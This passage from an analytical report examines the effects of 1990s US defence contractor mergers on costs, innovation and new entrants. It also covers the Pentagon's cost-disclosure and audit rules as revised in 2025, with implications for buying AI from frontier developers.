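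Carril and Duggan also counted how often the Pentagon modified or terminated contracts, because renegotiation is expensive. Both became less common in more concentrated markets, although the result for terminations was weak. This isn't necessarily good news, because cost-plus contracts may need less renegotiation when the government already pays for overruns. Their estimates also imply that a merger of two firms with 10% of the market each would reduce modifications by 1.7 percentage points, but the average they give is only 0.94% of contract actions. They give the same average for terminations, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

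The third test is the most informative. The Pentagon has to report the costs of its largest weapons programmes to Congress, and Carril and Duggan used these reports to follow 194 programmes, 118 run by companies that took part in the four mergers and 76 run by other companies. For each programme whose contractor merged, they compared the change in its estimated cost after the merger to the change over the same years in programmes whose contractors did not merge.

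After a merger, a programme's estimated total cost was about 1.6% higher than the comparison would predict. The difference was not statistically significant, and Carril and Duggan interpret it as evidence that consolidation did not raise costs substantially.

However, the margin of error is large. Their estimate is 0.0164, measured in logarithms, with a standard error of 0.0562. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

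0.0164 ± 1.96 × 0.0562 = −0.094 to 0.127

Converted from logarithms, the result ranges from a 9% fall in cost to a 13% rise. The average programme in the data cost about $14 billion in 2016 prices, so a 13% rise would add about $1.8 billion per programme. The result rules out a disastrous increase in the cost of weapons, such as a third, but mergers could still have raised costs enough for most taxpayers to care.

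Because total cost also depends on how many aircraft or missiles the Pentagon orders, Carril and Duggan looked at yearly growth in cost after adjusting for quantity. Growth was 2.4 percentage points a year lower after a merger, with a 95% range from 6.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher. This is better evidence than the estimate for total cost, but the range still includes an extra 1.9 points a year, which would add nearly 10% over five years.

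Only 30 of the sample's 118 programmes run by merging companies have data from both before and after the merger, and those 30 provide most of the information about its effect. The Pentagon had chosen the contractor for each of them before the companies merged. The test therefore mostly shows whether companies raised the cost of weapons they had already agreed to develop or build. It provides much less evidence about programmes that began after the mergers, when fewer companies could bid.

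If the mergers let all contractors charge more, including those that did not merge, the comparison would miss that too. Carril and Duggan acknowledge this, but point out that cost growth did not rise sharply in either group.

### The savings that the Pentagon reported

The Pentagon made its own estimates of how much the mergers reduced costs, because it had to project savings before paying for restructuring. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) gives the totals for seven deals, including the mergers that formed Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin but not Boeing's or Raytheon's mergers.

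| Pentagon's share | Projected | Reported by late 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Restructuring costs | $856 million | $315 million paid |
| Savings | $4,118 million | $2,462 million |
| Net savings | $3,262 million | $2,147 million |

The Pentagon expected to save $4.81 for every dollar it paid. The net savings of $2.1 billion reported by late 1997 look better than they should, because the savings came early while the department spread its payments out until 2004. The 1997 figure included 60% of the projected savings but only 37% of the projected costs. For Lockheed Martin, the department had counted $1.4 billion in savings and paid just $50 million of an expected $406 million.

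Restructuring after the mergers produced some real savings. GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) examined selected changes at the merged companies and found that these changes had cut operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. Defence contracts cost less than they would have if the companies had merged without reorganising.

The projected savings of billions of dollars are more doubtful. Lockheed Martin accounted for about 70% of the net total, and auditors found problems with its figures. It attributed $489 million in savings to better business practices at one location. Company officials admitted they could have made some of these improvements without restructuring, but argued that the merger helped them overcome internal resistance. The same part of the company credited restructuring with eliminating 1,153 support jobs in 1995, but before it merged, Lockheed had already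 been planning to cut 849 jobs there. GAO calculated that this could have overstated the savings by $170 million.

In April 1998, Cooper recommended that the Pentagon's auditors check whether savings depended on restructuring. The department disagreed, replying that if savings would far exceed costs, there was usually no reason to argue about whether the savings could have happened without restructuring. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay a company's bill, but it makes the resulting figures a poor measure of what mergers achieved.

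The Pentagon's figures for savings already achieved were not much more reliable than its projections, because it generally calculated both in the same way. It rarely checked how actual contract prices had changed. GAO tried to isolate the effect of mergers on those prices but could not. In one example, the Navy bought 25 pieces of test equipment for $1,270,524 each before Martin Marietta acquired General Electric's aerospace business, and another 25 for $1,246,230 each afterwards. The price fell by about 2%, but companies also tend to get faster at making something as they make more of it. Neither GAO nor the company could determine how much of the reduction came from the merger.

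Lower costs also did not automatically lead to lower prices. After announcing a deal, companies took an average of 21 months to include the expected savings in the rates they used to price new contracts. In the meantime, the Pentagon signed or modified more than 600 fixed-price contracts with them, worth about $3.9 billion. Its contracting officers could have added a clause allowing the Pentagon to reopen the price later, but they rarely did. One who did got $1.8 million off a $48.5 million contract for howitzers.

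The projected savings would have been small even if the Pentagon had received all of them. Cooper calculated that they equalled about 0.5% of the department's research and procurement budgets for 1993 to 2000, which totalled $658 billion. Officials generally ignored the savings when preparing budgets. A senior budget official could recall only one exception. After Raytheon bought Hughes, the department considered cutting the budgets for two missile programmes but let them keep the money, which Navy officials said was spent on additional missiles.

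The savings are compatible with Carril and Duggan's results. Lockheed Martin's projected net savings would be roughly 2% or 3% of its Pentagon contracts over five years, and a change that small would fall within the margin of error of their estimates.

The Pentagon's estimates also leave out the main possible harm from a merger, the loss of a competitor. Hensel gives an example from 1997, when the Pentagon's Paul Kaminski said that competition between Hughes and Raytheon for missile contracts had saved hundreds of millions of dollars and taken 70% off Hughes's original price. Raytheon bought Hughes later that year. The Pentagon could count the savings from closing a duplicate factory, but not the discounts the two companies would have offered if they had kept competing.

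### Hensel's before-and-after comparisons

Hensel (2010), in *Can Industry Consolidation Lead to Greater Efficiencies?*, also found little sign that mergers made weapons more expensive. Between 39% and 44% of the weapons systems she studied had a statistically significant change in total or unit cost after their manufacturer merged. Unit costs fell somewhat more often than they rose. Army and Navy systems generally became cheaper per unit, while Air Force results were mixed.

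An earlier version, the 2007 paper that also contained her correlations between mergers and spending, describes the method in detail. She took 28 systems and estimated an equation for each one:

estimated cost = constant + b1 × (time) + b2 × (after the merger)

The last variable is 0 before the merger and 1 afterwards, so b2 measures any jump or drop in cost at that point relative to its trend. Costs fell significantly for 11 or 12 systems and rose significantly for 4 to 6, depending on when she assumed the merger took effect. Raytheon was the only large contractor with more increases than decreases.

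This method cannot separate the effects of a merger from those of other changes at about the same time. For example, Hensel estimates that the cost of the Titan IV rocket programme fell by about $9.6 billion after Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, and she counts this as one of the reductions. But Cooper reports that the Air Force was also cutting the number of rockets it planned to buy. Lockheed Martin itself claimed that restructuring had saved the programme just over $600 million, and programme officials said they could not put a precise figure on the benefit.

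Hensel's 2007 paper also wrongly states that every system with a significant change after Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas became cheaper. By her own estimates, the cost of the C-17 transport aircraft, which she lists among the affected systems, rose by about $17.7 billion. An increase that large probably has more to do with how many aircraft the Air Force ordered than with the merger.

Her 2010 article also looked at unit costs, which should help, but unit costs have the opposite problem. If the Pentagon orders fewer aircraft, each one carries a larger share of the development costs and so appears more expensive, even if the contractor is no less efficient.

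Carril and Duggan used the same reports to Congress as Hensel but added programmes whose contractors had not merged, so their results deserve more weight. Hensel's work is still a useful check, because a large and general increase in costs after the mergers would probably have appeared in her figures too.

### Whether buyer power held prices down

Carril and Duggan found that consolidation led to more of the contracts that officials consider wasteful, but they could not find the waste. They suggest that the main explanation is the government's power as a buyer. The US government provides about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue, so the company has a lot to lose from annoying it. The Pentagon can withhold future contracts or cancel a programme that becomes too expensive.

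It is plausible that the Pentagon's buyer power restrained prices, but Carril and Duggan did not test this. They inferred it from the absence of a detectable cost increase, and they say more research is needed. One test would be to compare products that only the Pentagon buys with products, such as computers, that have many other buyers. If buyer power restrained prices, mergers should have raised them more in the second group.

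The result has other possible explanations. Restructuring savings may have cancelled out higher profit margins. The government may also have limited prices by using its legal right to audit a supplier's costs, which it has even when there is no other supplier. Or there may have been less competition before the mergers than the number of companies suggests. In 1990, only 26% of McDonnell Douglas's contract actions and 28% of General Dynamics' came from competitions. A company that already holds most of its contracts without competition may not gain much from buying a rival.

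The results on contract terms also fit poorly with the buyer-power explanation. If the Pentagon was strong enough to stop merged companies from raising prices, it is unclear why it would accept more cost-plus contracts from them. A supplier bears less risk under such a contract, so the same price is in effect a better one for the supplier. The two results fit together more easily if officials preferred cost-plus contracts for their own reasons, for example because they were buying more products whose costs were hard to predict. Carril and Duggan's data cannot show whether that was the case.

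Consolidation also weakens buyer power. The threat to give the next contract to another company works well with eight suppliers and less well with three. With one supplier, the buyer can only threaten to delay, buy less or go without, and a military that needs the weapon may not want to do any of these. So even if buyer power protected the Pentagon through the mergers of the 1990s, it might not protect it from further ones. Governments buying AI would have less of this protection from the start, because they account for a much smaller share of developers' sales.

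Carril and Duggan could not measure the quality of the weapons, and I would view the evidence differently if quality had fallen. A contractor facing less competition might keep its price the same and do less field testing. Carril and Duggan also warn that a few giant companies might gain too much influence over the officials who award contracts. Such influence might not show up as a cost overrun, since the officials could agree to a generous price at the start.

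### After 2001

Carril and Duggan's data stop in 2001, only four years after the last of the big mergers, which is a short time in an industry where programmes last for decades. Budgets were also falling for most of the period, and companies were desperate for work. They might have behaved differently once budgets began to grow quickly after the September 2001 attacks, because a contractor with plenty of orders has less to fear from a dissatisfied customer.

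Later evidence is thin. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group critical of defence mergers, acknowledges in *The Incredibly Shrinking Defense Industry* that there has been little research on how such mergers affect cost and innovation.

Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors*, studied contract performance rather than prices. They found that in more consolidated sectors, contracts exceeded their agreed cost ceilings more often, but the government terminated contracts less often. Less competition for contracts was associated with the same two outcomes.

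The first of these results is a reason to doubt that consolidation was harmless, but it is a correlation, and a contract can also breach its ceiling because the government asked for more work. The second agrees with Carril and Duggan's weak finding on terminations. Fewer terminations might mean that contractors performed better, or that the government had lost buyer power and officials were reluctant to dismiss contractors they could not replace.

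A convincing study of prices would need to track what the Pentagon paid for comparable products over many years and adjust for changes in quantity and quality. In 1998 GAO had access to the companies' own records and still could not separate the effect of restructuring from other changes. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2025 that a lack of staff and money limited how many new mergers they could review.

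## What consolidation did to innovation and new entrants

A contractor with few rivals can do harm by investing less in new ideas, even if it keeps its prices steady. The big defence companies became less innovative than other American firms, judging by their patents. The mergers were probably not the main reason, because small firms that did research for the Pentagon declined in much the same way. There is better evidence that the way the Pentagon buys research affects how much innovation it gets.

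### The big contractors' patents

Officials had complained for years that the prime contractors were falling behind. Howell, Rathje and colleagues found no study that had measured the decline, so they measured it themselves in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024). They traced every defence contractor bought since 1976 by the eight largest contractors of the past two decades. Together, these companies went from about 225 separate firms in 1976 to six by 2020, while their share of the Pentagon's contract money stayed at roughly 35%.

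Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so a patent with many later citations has probably been useful to other people. Howell and colleagues divided each patent's citations by the average for patents in the same narrow field and year. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.2 if that average is 10. The score therefore measures how useful a company's typical patent is, not how many patents it has.

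*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by Howell and colleagues for Microeconomic Insights, reports that the group scored about 15% above average in 1976 and 15% below it in 2019. Without the citations that these companies made to their own and one another's patents, the 2019 figure is 40% below average. The underlying paper puts the same measure at 60% below. A score of 0.6 would be 40% below average, so one of the two figures may be a slip. Either way, companies outside defence came to find the group's patents much less useful.

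Citations are a poor guide to military value. A company cannot publish the details of a secret radar, so nobody can cite some of its best work. Secrecy alone does not easily explain the decline, because these companies did secret work in 1976 too. But the measure also excludes citations from other defence companies, whose engineers are the most likely to build on a better missile. The 40% figure is better evidence of what the rest of the economy gained from defence research than of the quality of the weapons.

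If the decline in citations began in the 1970s, the mergers of the 1990s cannot explain all of it. Howell and colleagues describe a decline over the whole period but think the key change came after the Cold War, when budgets fell and companies merged. They did not test whether citations fell faster after 1993, and they smoothed the yearly figures, which would make a sudden drop look gradual. The number of patents has a clearer turning point. It grew about as fast at the defence companies as elsewhere in the United States until the early 1990s, and more slowly afterwards.

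That timing is equally consistent with the mergers and the budget cuts. Howell and colleagues cite a 1995 case study of General Dynamics, which halved its research spending after the Cold War and moved money out of defence. The company was selling weapons businesses at the time rather than buying rivals, so a lack of competition is unlikely to be why it cut research.

Another of their measures is the share of a company's patents that fall in fields where it had never patented. This share seems to have risen a little during the big mergers, as one would expect when companies buy unfamiliar businesses. It then dropped, and by 2019 it was 60% lower than at other firms of similar age with a similar number of patents. Companies may feel less need to explore new fields when they can grow by buying rivals, or when their only customer tells them exactly what to make.

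The best reason to doubt that the mergers were the main cause is that citation scores also fell at much smaller firms, which had not merged into giants. The Small Business Innovation Research programme, which Congress created in 1982, pays firms with fewer than 500 employees to do research for federal agencies. Howell and colleagues found that scores for firms that had won the Air Force's traditional awards have fallen since the 1990s, much like those of the primes. The likelier causes are ones that affected large and small suppliers alike, such as the Pentagon's way of buying or the rapid growth of civilian technology. The mergers could still have hurt small firms indirectly, since many of them sell to the primes.

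### Open and narrow calls for research

The Air Force has traditionally told small firms exactly what it wants. One of its calls for proposals was for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added open calls, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared to $150,000 for nine months for conventional ones.

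Howell and colleagues used the proposal scores to estimate the effect of each kind of award. Three evaluators scored every proposal, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. Firms that just missed the cutoff were probably much like those that just made it, so the award is the likely reason for any later difference between them. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

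| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the programme | 16.6% | up 11.4 points | down 8.6 points (not significant) |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | up 11.8 points | down 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Any patent | 11.2% | up 8.9 points | down 8.7 points (weakly significant) |
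| Unusually original patent | 3.6% | up 7.0 points | down 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Repeated awards from the programme | 3.1% | down 0.7 points (not significant) | up 9.3 points (weakly significant) |

Open awards helped firms sell to the military, attract investors and patent inventions. Conventional awards mainly helped firms win further awards. Their effect on repeat awards was smaller, at about 3 points, but more certain in a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003.

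The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The open awards came from only six rounds of competition, and the estimated range for the effect on Pentagon contracts is roughly 2 to 21 points. Howell and colleagues treat such a contract as a sign that the military has adopted the firm's technology, but they could match contracts only to firms, so a contract may have been for something else. One of the four authors works for the Air Force, which runs the programme, and another was an unpaid government employee while doing the research.

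Open calls also attracted different firms, which were more likely to have investors already and to be in places like Silicon Valley, but this does not seem to explain the results. Among 507 firms that had first applied to a conventional call and later to an open one, winning the open award still raised the chance of a Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional calls led to more patents when they were less specific.

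An open award may work because it lets a firm show the Pentagon something officials didn't know they could buy. A start-up can then tell investors that a very large customer is interested.

SBTC (2022), a trade group for small firms that depend on the programme, disputed this way of judging it in comments on earlier Air Force papers. It argued that patents and venture capital do not show that the military will use a technology. The objection is fair for those two measures, but not for the one based on Pentagon contracts. Schwandt and McGinn, in *Are SBIR "Mills" Truly a Problem?*, defend the repeat winners that critics call "mills", finding that these firms are more likely than other winners to become substantial defence contractors. But firms that are good at winning awards may also be good at winning contracts, whether or not the awards help them.

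The study is strong evidence that a buyer's specifications can discourage innovation, but it is not evidence about mergers, because every applicant was a small firm and Howell and colleagues did not compare markets that had many suppliers with markets that had few. They did find that the results did not depend on the number of applicants in each competition.

### Whether the mergers cut defence off from commercial technology

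Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, thinks the worst result of the 1993 dinner was the "decoupling of commercial innovation from defense". He argued this in a 2024 essay, which he attached to his January 2025 Senate testimony (Sankar, 2025, *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). He writes that companies specialising in defence received 6% of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and now receive 86%. Chrysler used to make missiles as well as cars, Ford made satellites, and the cereal company General Mills made artillery. Sankar argues that consolidation produced conformity and drove out the founders and engineers who had the best ideas.

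Mullins replies that the separation came before the dinner. Chrysler sold its defence division in 1982, and by the late 1980s IBM and other companies were declining to compete for Pentagon contracts because of the risk. Sankar himself writes that Ford stopped making satellites in 1990. At least two of his three examples had therefore left all or much of the business before the dinner.

Diversified companies also did their military and civilian work in separate divisions and plants. A weapons engineer at a car company may have learned little from the people designing cars, so the 6% figure probably exaggerates how much commercial technology reached the military. Weapons markets were not very competitive even before the mergers. In 1989 the four largest suppliers had 97% of the business in fighter aircraft and 99% in nuclear submarines.

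Mullins also points out that the officials who encouraged the mergers were trying to bring in commercial suppliers. In 1986 William Perry led the work on purchasing for the Packard Commission, a presidential panel chaired by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. The commission recommended that the Pentagon buy more off-the-shelf products, and Perry tried to put this into practice when he returned there under Clinton. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 required officials to prefer commercial products wherever practicable and exempted more of these products from special rules. A senior official said the act gave the department 95% of what it needed.

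The reforms are good evidence of what officials intended, but they did not work very well. In the defence acts for fiscal years 2016 to 2018, Congress tried again to simplify commercial purchases, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). Mullins agrees that the Pentagon still struggles to get new technology quickly, and suggests several possible reasons, including a lack of skilled purchasing staff.

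Mullins is right about the dates, but the mergers probably widened the gap between the defence industry and commercial business. When a diversified company sells its weapons division to a defence specialist, the sale both consolidates the defence industry and separates it from commercial work. General Electric, Texas Instruments and General Motors, which owned Hughes, sold defence businesses to the merging companies. Some of them might have closed or sold those businesses anyway, but the Pentagon's encouragement of mergers made it easier to find a buyer.

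In his testimony, Sankar put more of the blame on the Pentagon. He said that it is the only customer, that it specifies too much, and that its rules and five-year plans drive away companies with better options. He has an interest in this argument, since his company competes with the primes and calls itself the first software prime contractor, as Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) reports. Even so, the Air Force study supports this argument much better than it supports his argument about mergers.

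### How SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril got in

New companies took a long time to break into the market. In 2010, SpaceX became the first new American defence company after the Cold War to be worth more than $1 billion, according to *Giants and the Myth of America's New Defense Consolidation* (Walker, 2025). It was followed by Palantir and by Walker's employer, Anduril, which makes drones and military software.

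In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, which left the Air Force with one supplier for launching its large satellites. SpaceX, which already had NASA and commercial satellite companies as customers, sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete. They settled in January 2015, and the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket for military launches that May.

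Sankar writes that SpaceX reduced launch costs by 85% and spent $400 million developing a rocket that NASA had expected to cost $4 billion. Some of the savings came from new technology, and Sankar credits the absence of cost-plus contracts for much of them. But if a newcomer could cut costs so far, the established companies had probably been far less efficient than they could have been. Carril and Duggan's comparison of weapons programmes could not have detected this kind of waste, because it compared the established contractors only with one another.

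Palantir also went to court, and in 2016 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had violated the 1994 streamlining act by planning to pay for a new intelligence system without properly considering commercial products like Palantir's. The reform that Mullins describes did help a commercial supplier get in, but only after 22 years and a lawsuit. Palantir could wait because it had other customers. Sankar told the Hudson Institute that more than half of its business is commercial.

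According to Howell and colleagues, Anduril's first government contract was an award through an Air Force open call in 2019, two years after the company started. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts. In 2024 the Air Force chose it over Boeing and Lockheed Martin as one of two companies to build a new kind of combat drone. But Anduril already had venture capital and might well have succeeded without the 2019 award.

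Unlike most small suppliers, all three had money from commercial customers or investors to support them while they waited for the Pentagon. The department has plenty of small suppliers but has had much more trouble attracting new ones. Firms with fewer than 500 employees still receive about a third of its research money, by Howell and colleagues' estimate. In the 2010s, however, only 20% to 25% of the money for its initial small-business awards went to firms that had not won one in the previous three years.

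### Whether the newcomers are consolidating too

Some critics think the newcomers are already repeating the 1990s. Hooper (2025), in *Another Last Supper and a New Era of Defense Giants*, points out that Anduril has bought three smaller companies and that Shield AI, another drone maker, has bought two. He expects the military's demand for systems that work together to favour large suppliers that can provide everything. He argues that once one company runs a whole programme, the government cannot replace it and has to accept its terms. Hooper works for a firm that advises small defence businesses.

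Walker replies that these purchases were tiny. The three companies Anduril bought had 151 employees in total, whereas Lockheed and Martin Marietta were among the largest contractors in the country when they merged. All new defence technology companies together receive less than 1% of Pentagon contract awards, while the five largest primes receive more than 33%. Walker also argues that buying a small company can increase competition. Anduril's purchase of Blue Force Technologies, an aircraft maker with 81 employees, helped it beat three primes in the drone competition.

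Walker has the stronger argument about the present, because a purchase that turns a small parts maker into a serious rival to Boeing adds a competitor, whereas the 1990s mergers combined companies that were already rivals. His figures are less reassuring about the future. Investors value Anduril at a quarter of what Lockheed Martin is worth, which he takes as a sign of how small it still is, but a company with such a small share of sales could be worth that much only if investors expect it to become a giant.

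Whether that would be a problem depends on how many companies can still bid for each kind of system. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* recommends asking, before every major purchase, whether the government will have credible alternatives for as long as it uses the system. This is a better test than counting acquisitions, because the government could lose its alternatives without any acquisition, for example if the military came to rely on software that only Anduril could maintain.

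### Dependence on one buyer

The defence primes of the 1990s stagnated while they depended on one buyer and designed their products to its specifications. Frontier AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, and they lose customers quickly if a competitor releases a better model. Because of this difference, having fewer AI developers would not necessarily reduce innovation as it did among the primes, though a merger between two of them could still slow progress by removing a rival.

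The risk is greater for companies, or parts of companies, that build AI only for the government. If a developer set up a separate division for classified military models, that division could gradually become isolated from the commercial one, as the weapons divisions of car and computer companies did. Governments can reduce this risk by buying products that also have to compete in the commercial market. They may also benefit from models that anyone can download and adapt. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) suggests that such models could give the Pentagon a wider choice of suppliers.

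The Air Force's experience may also be useful for AI safety research. A government that wants better ways to test models for dangerous abilities could specify the tests in detail or invite researchers to propose their own. The study of small defence firms is only indirect evidence, but it supports spending at least part of the budget on the second approach.

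## How the government audits a supplier it cannot easily replace

A buyer with only one supplier cannot compare bids, so it has to judge the price by finding out what the product costs to make. To do that, it needs a legal right to see the supplier's figures and staff who can check them. American law gives the Pentagon the right to see these figures for many large contracts, but Congress has been adding exemptions since the 1990s and widened them sharply in December 2025. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can now avoid most of the rules.

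### When a supplier has to disclose its costs

Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 because suppliers knew much more about their own costs than the officials they negotiated with. The law now has a different name, but people still call it TINA. When competition does not set the price, the law requires a supplier to disclose facts about its costs, such as subcontractors' quotes, wage rates and the hours the last batch took. The supplier must certify that these facts, known as certified cost or pricing data, were accurate, complete and current when the two sides agreed on the price.

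Small contracts are exempt. The threshold rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), a blog post by lawyers who advise contractors. Older contracts keep the lower threshold, generally even when they are modified later, so both thresholds will apply for years.

Many larger contracts are exempt too. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions* to the law cover contracts where competition or regulation set the price, and purchases of commercial products. The head of a purchasing office can also waive the requirement in exceptional cases, but must give written reasons.

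The définition of "competition" matters when there are few suppliers. Until December 2025, the Pentagon needed at least two viable bids before it could treat a price as competitive. Congress then replaced that test with the vaguer phrase "adequate price competition". Under the rules for civilian agencies, a single bid can count as competitive if officials reasonably expected a second, and the new wording could let the Pentagon do the same. The Project On Government Oversight, which wants a stricter definition, says the Pentagon often receives only one bid.

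Even two suppliers may not compete hard. If the Pentagon always gives each of two missile makers part of the order to keep both in business, the higher bidder still gets work and has less reason to cut its price. The *Prohibition on obtaining certified cost or pricing data* section of DFARS, the defence procurement regulation, therefore requires officials to decide case by case whether price competition in such programmes is adequate.

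### What follows from a false certificate

Suppose a missile maker certifies that it expects to pay $100,000 for each rocket motor, when it already has a quote for $80,000. If the Pentagon orders 200 missiles, the certificate overstates the cost by $4 million. Lawyers call this defective pricing. The government can cut the contract price by the overstatement, plus any overhead and profit calculated on it, and charge interest. If the company knew its data were wrong, it owes a penalty equal to the overpayment.

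A company that lied may also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Private citizens can bring such a suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so employees have a reason to report fraud.

The law removes the supplier's advantage in information but does not require it to offer a low price. A supplier can disclose all its costs truthfully and still ask for a 40% profit. The official then has to bargain, and a supplier without rivals still has the stronger position.

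### The accounting rules and the people who check them

A company that makes both airliners and bombers could move costs from one to the other on paper. The 19 cost accounting standards are meant to prevent this by requiring a supplier to estimate, record and bill its costs consistently. For example, if it charges the Pentagon directly for an engineer's time on a bomber, it cannot also include the same kind of work in the overhead it spreads across all its contracts. Companies under full coverage must follow all 19 and describe their accounting methods in a disclosure statement. Those under modified coverage follow four, which Liberaltus Consulting lists. Separate rules, called the cost principles, determine which expenses a supplier can charge to the government.

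Two agencies do most of the checking. Accountants at the Defense Contract Audit Agency examine proposals before officials agree to a price, review the bills on cost-plus contracts, and sometimes check later whether the data a contractor certified were complete. They advise the contracting officer, who makes the decision. The Defense Contract Management Agency oversees contracts after the Pentagon signs them. It keeps resident staff at the largest contractors' plants, where they inspect products, track delivery schedules, and check whether the contractor's purchasing and accounting systems are reliable.

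Consolidation creates more work for the officials who audit contractors. Carril and Duggan found that mergers reduced competition for contracts in the affected markets. When officials have fewer prices to compare, they have to examine more costs. Comparing three bids for a radar might take days, while auditing one bid means checking labour hours, overhead rates and hundreds of subcontractors' quotes.

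### Half the staff

While its suppliers were merging, the Pentagon cut the staff who write, negotiate, manage and audit its contracts. Mullins reports that this defence acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. In 1995 the chair of the House subcommittee on procurement complained that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers". The House voted to dismiss 30,000 of them within a year. The final law cut 15,000 jobs and required a plan for reducing the workforce by up to a quarter.

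Contract spending fell as well, but only by about 12% between 1990 and 2000, so each remaining employee was responsible for roughly three-quarters more spending than before. Between 2001 and 2015 the workforce grew by 21%, but the value of contracts grew by 43%, which raised spending per employee by roughly another 18%.

These figures are only a rough guide to the Pentagon's ability to audit, because the acquisition workforce also includes engineers and programme managers. The reformers of the 1990s argued, reasonably, that the Pentagon would need fewer people to study costs if it bought more commercial products at market prices. But weapons such as missiles and submarines have no commercial market, and the companies that made them were the ones merging.

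Mullins argues that an industry with fewer suppliers needs more skilled and aggressive contract management, because this becomes the government's main way of getting value for money. She also thinks the government lost other experts besides auditors. The Navy let most of its architects and engineers go in the 1990s and now struggles to buy ships on time and on budget. An accountant can check that a shipyard paid for 10,000 hours of welding, but an engineer is needed to judge whether 6,000 would have been enough.

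### Commercial products

The law exempts commercial products from cost disclosure because the market has already tested their price. If millions of people buy a laptop for $1,000, the Pentagon doesn't need to know what it cost to make. In 1994 Congress expanded the definition of a commercial item in the streamlining act that Perry's reformers wanted. In 1996 it simplified the exemption to cover the purchase of any commercial item.

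The exemption works less well for a product that is legally commercial but has few real buyers. The status can also last a long time, because once any part of the Pentagon decides that a product is commercial, officials elsewhere in the department may presume that it still is. An official who wants to buy it under the ordinary rules has to ask the head of the purchasing office to review the decision.

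Most AI models that the Pentagon buys should count as commercial, because developers sell access to businesses and the public. Officials can compare the price with what other customers pay, which they cannot do for a nuclear submarine. The comparison becomes less useful when a developer adapts a model for secret military work that nobody else buys.

A developer that is exempt from disclosing its costs can lose that exemption if it makes adaptations of a kind not usually sold to the public. On new contracts, this happens only if the adaptations cost more than $10 million or 5% of the contract price, whichever is greater. On a $400 million contract, a developer could therefore charge up to $20 million for such changes without certifying any costs.

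The defence act of December 2025 pushed officials further in this direction. According to War on the Rocks, it made commercial buying the Pentagon's default and required senior officials to document decisions to choose a non-commercial supplier.

### Nontraditional contractors

Section 1826 of the same act created a broader exemption, which covers everything a "nontraditional defense contractor" sells to the Pentagon, whatever the product. The U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor* definition includes any entity that has gone at least a year without performing a Pentagon contract under full cost accounting coverage. Such a supplier does not have to certify its costs, follow the cost principles or let the Pentagon review its business systems.

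Congress wanted to attract companies that had avoided defence work because of the paperwork, but its definition of a nontraditional defence contractor (NDC) has no limit on size or age. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), by two lawyers who advise contractors, explains that a commercial firm of any size can qualify if its government work consists of commercial sales and fixed-price contracts won in competition. This probably describes most frontier AI developers.

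The lawyers also argue that large foreign arms makers qualify permanently, since the full accounting standards never apply to foreign firms. Because the test applies to each legal entity separately, a big American contractor might be able to use a subsidiary that qualifies. Nobody has settled these questions, and the lawyers warn that regulators may treat related companies as one.

The exemption also does not depend on how many competitors a supplier has. A start-up with ten rivals and the only maker of a vital product are both exempt, although the Pentagon needs cost data much more from the second. The head of the purchasing office can restore the requirements with a written decision, and the secretary of defense must then notify Congress of the waiver within 60 days. The lawyer Dan Ramish told Federal News Network, in *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025),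 that officials are unlikely to do this often because of the notice. The exemption does not apply to contracts with civilian agencies.

Officials still have to determine that an exempt supplier's price is reasonable, but they must rely on comparable sales and market prices.

| Rule | Before the December 2025 act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value above which a supplier must certify its costs | $2.5 million | $10 million, for contracts signed after 30 June 2026 |
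| What counts as competition | At least two viable bids | "Adequate price competition" |
| Contract value above which cost accounting standards apply | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Threshold for full coverage by all 19 standards | $50 million | $100 million |
| Approval limit for awards without competition | $10 million | $100 million |
| Nontraditional contractors | No general exemption | Exempt from certifying costs, cost principles and business-system reviews |

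*FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) gives the change in the accounting threshold, and *FY26 NDAA*, a summary by the law firm Taft, gives the figures for full coverage and for awards without competition. The exemption for nontraditional contractors took effect immediately, but the new accounting thresholds needed regulations, which were due by mid-2026.

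### Other transactions

The Pentagon can also avoid its normal purchasing rules by signing an "other transaction" agreement instead of a contract. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces these agreements to NASA, which first used them in the 1950s to keep up with the Soviet Union. The agreements are exempt from the main laws on competition and contract disputes as well, and the two sides can negotiate everything, including who owns the data and software.

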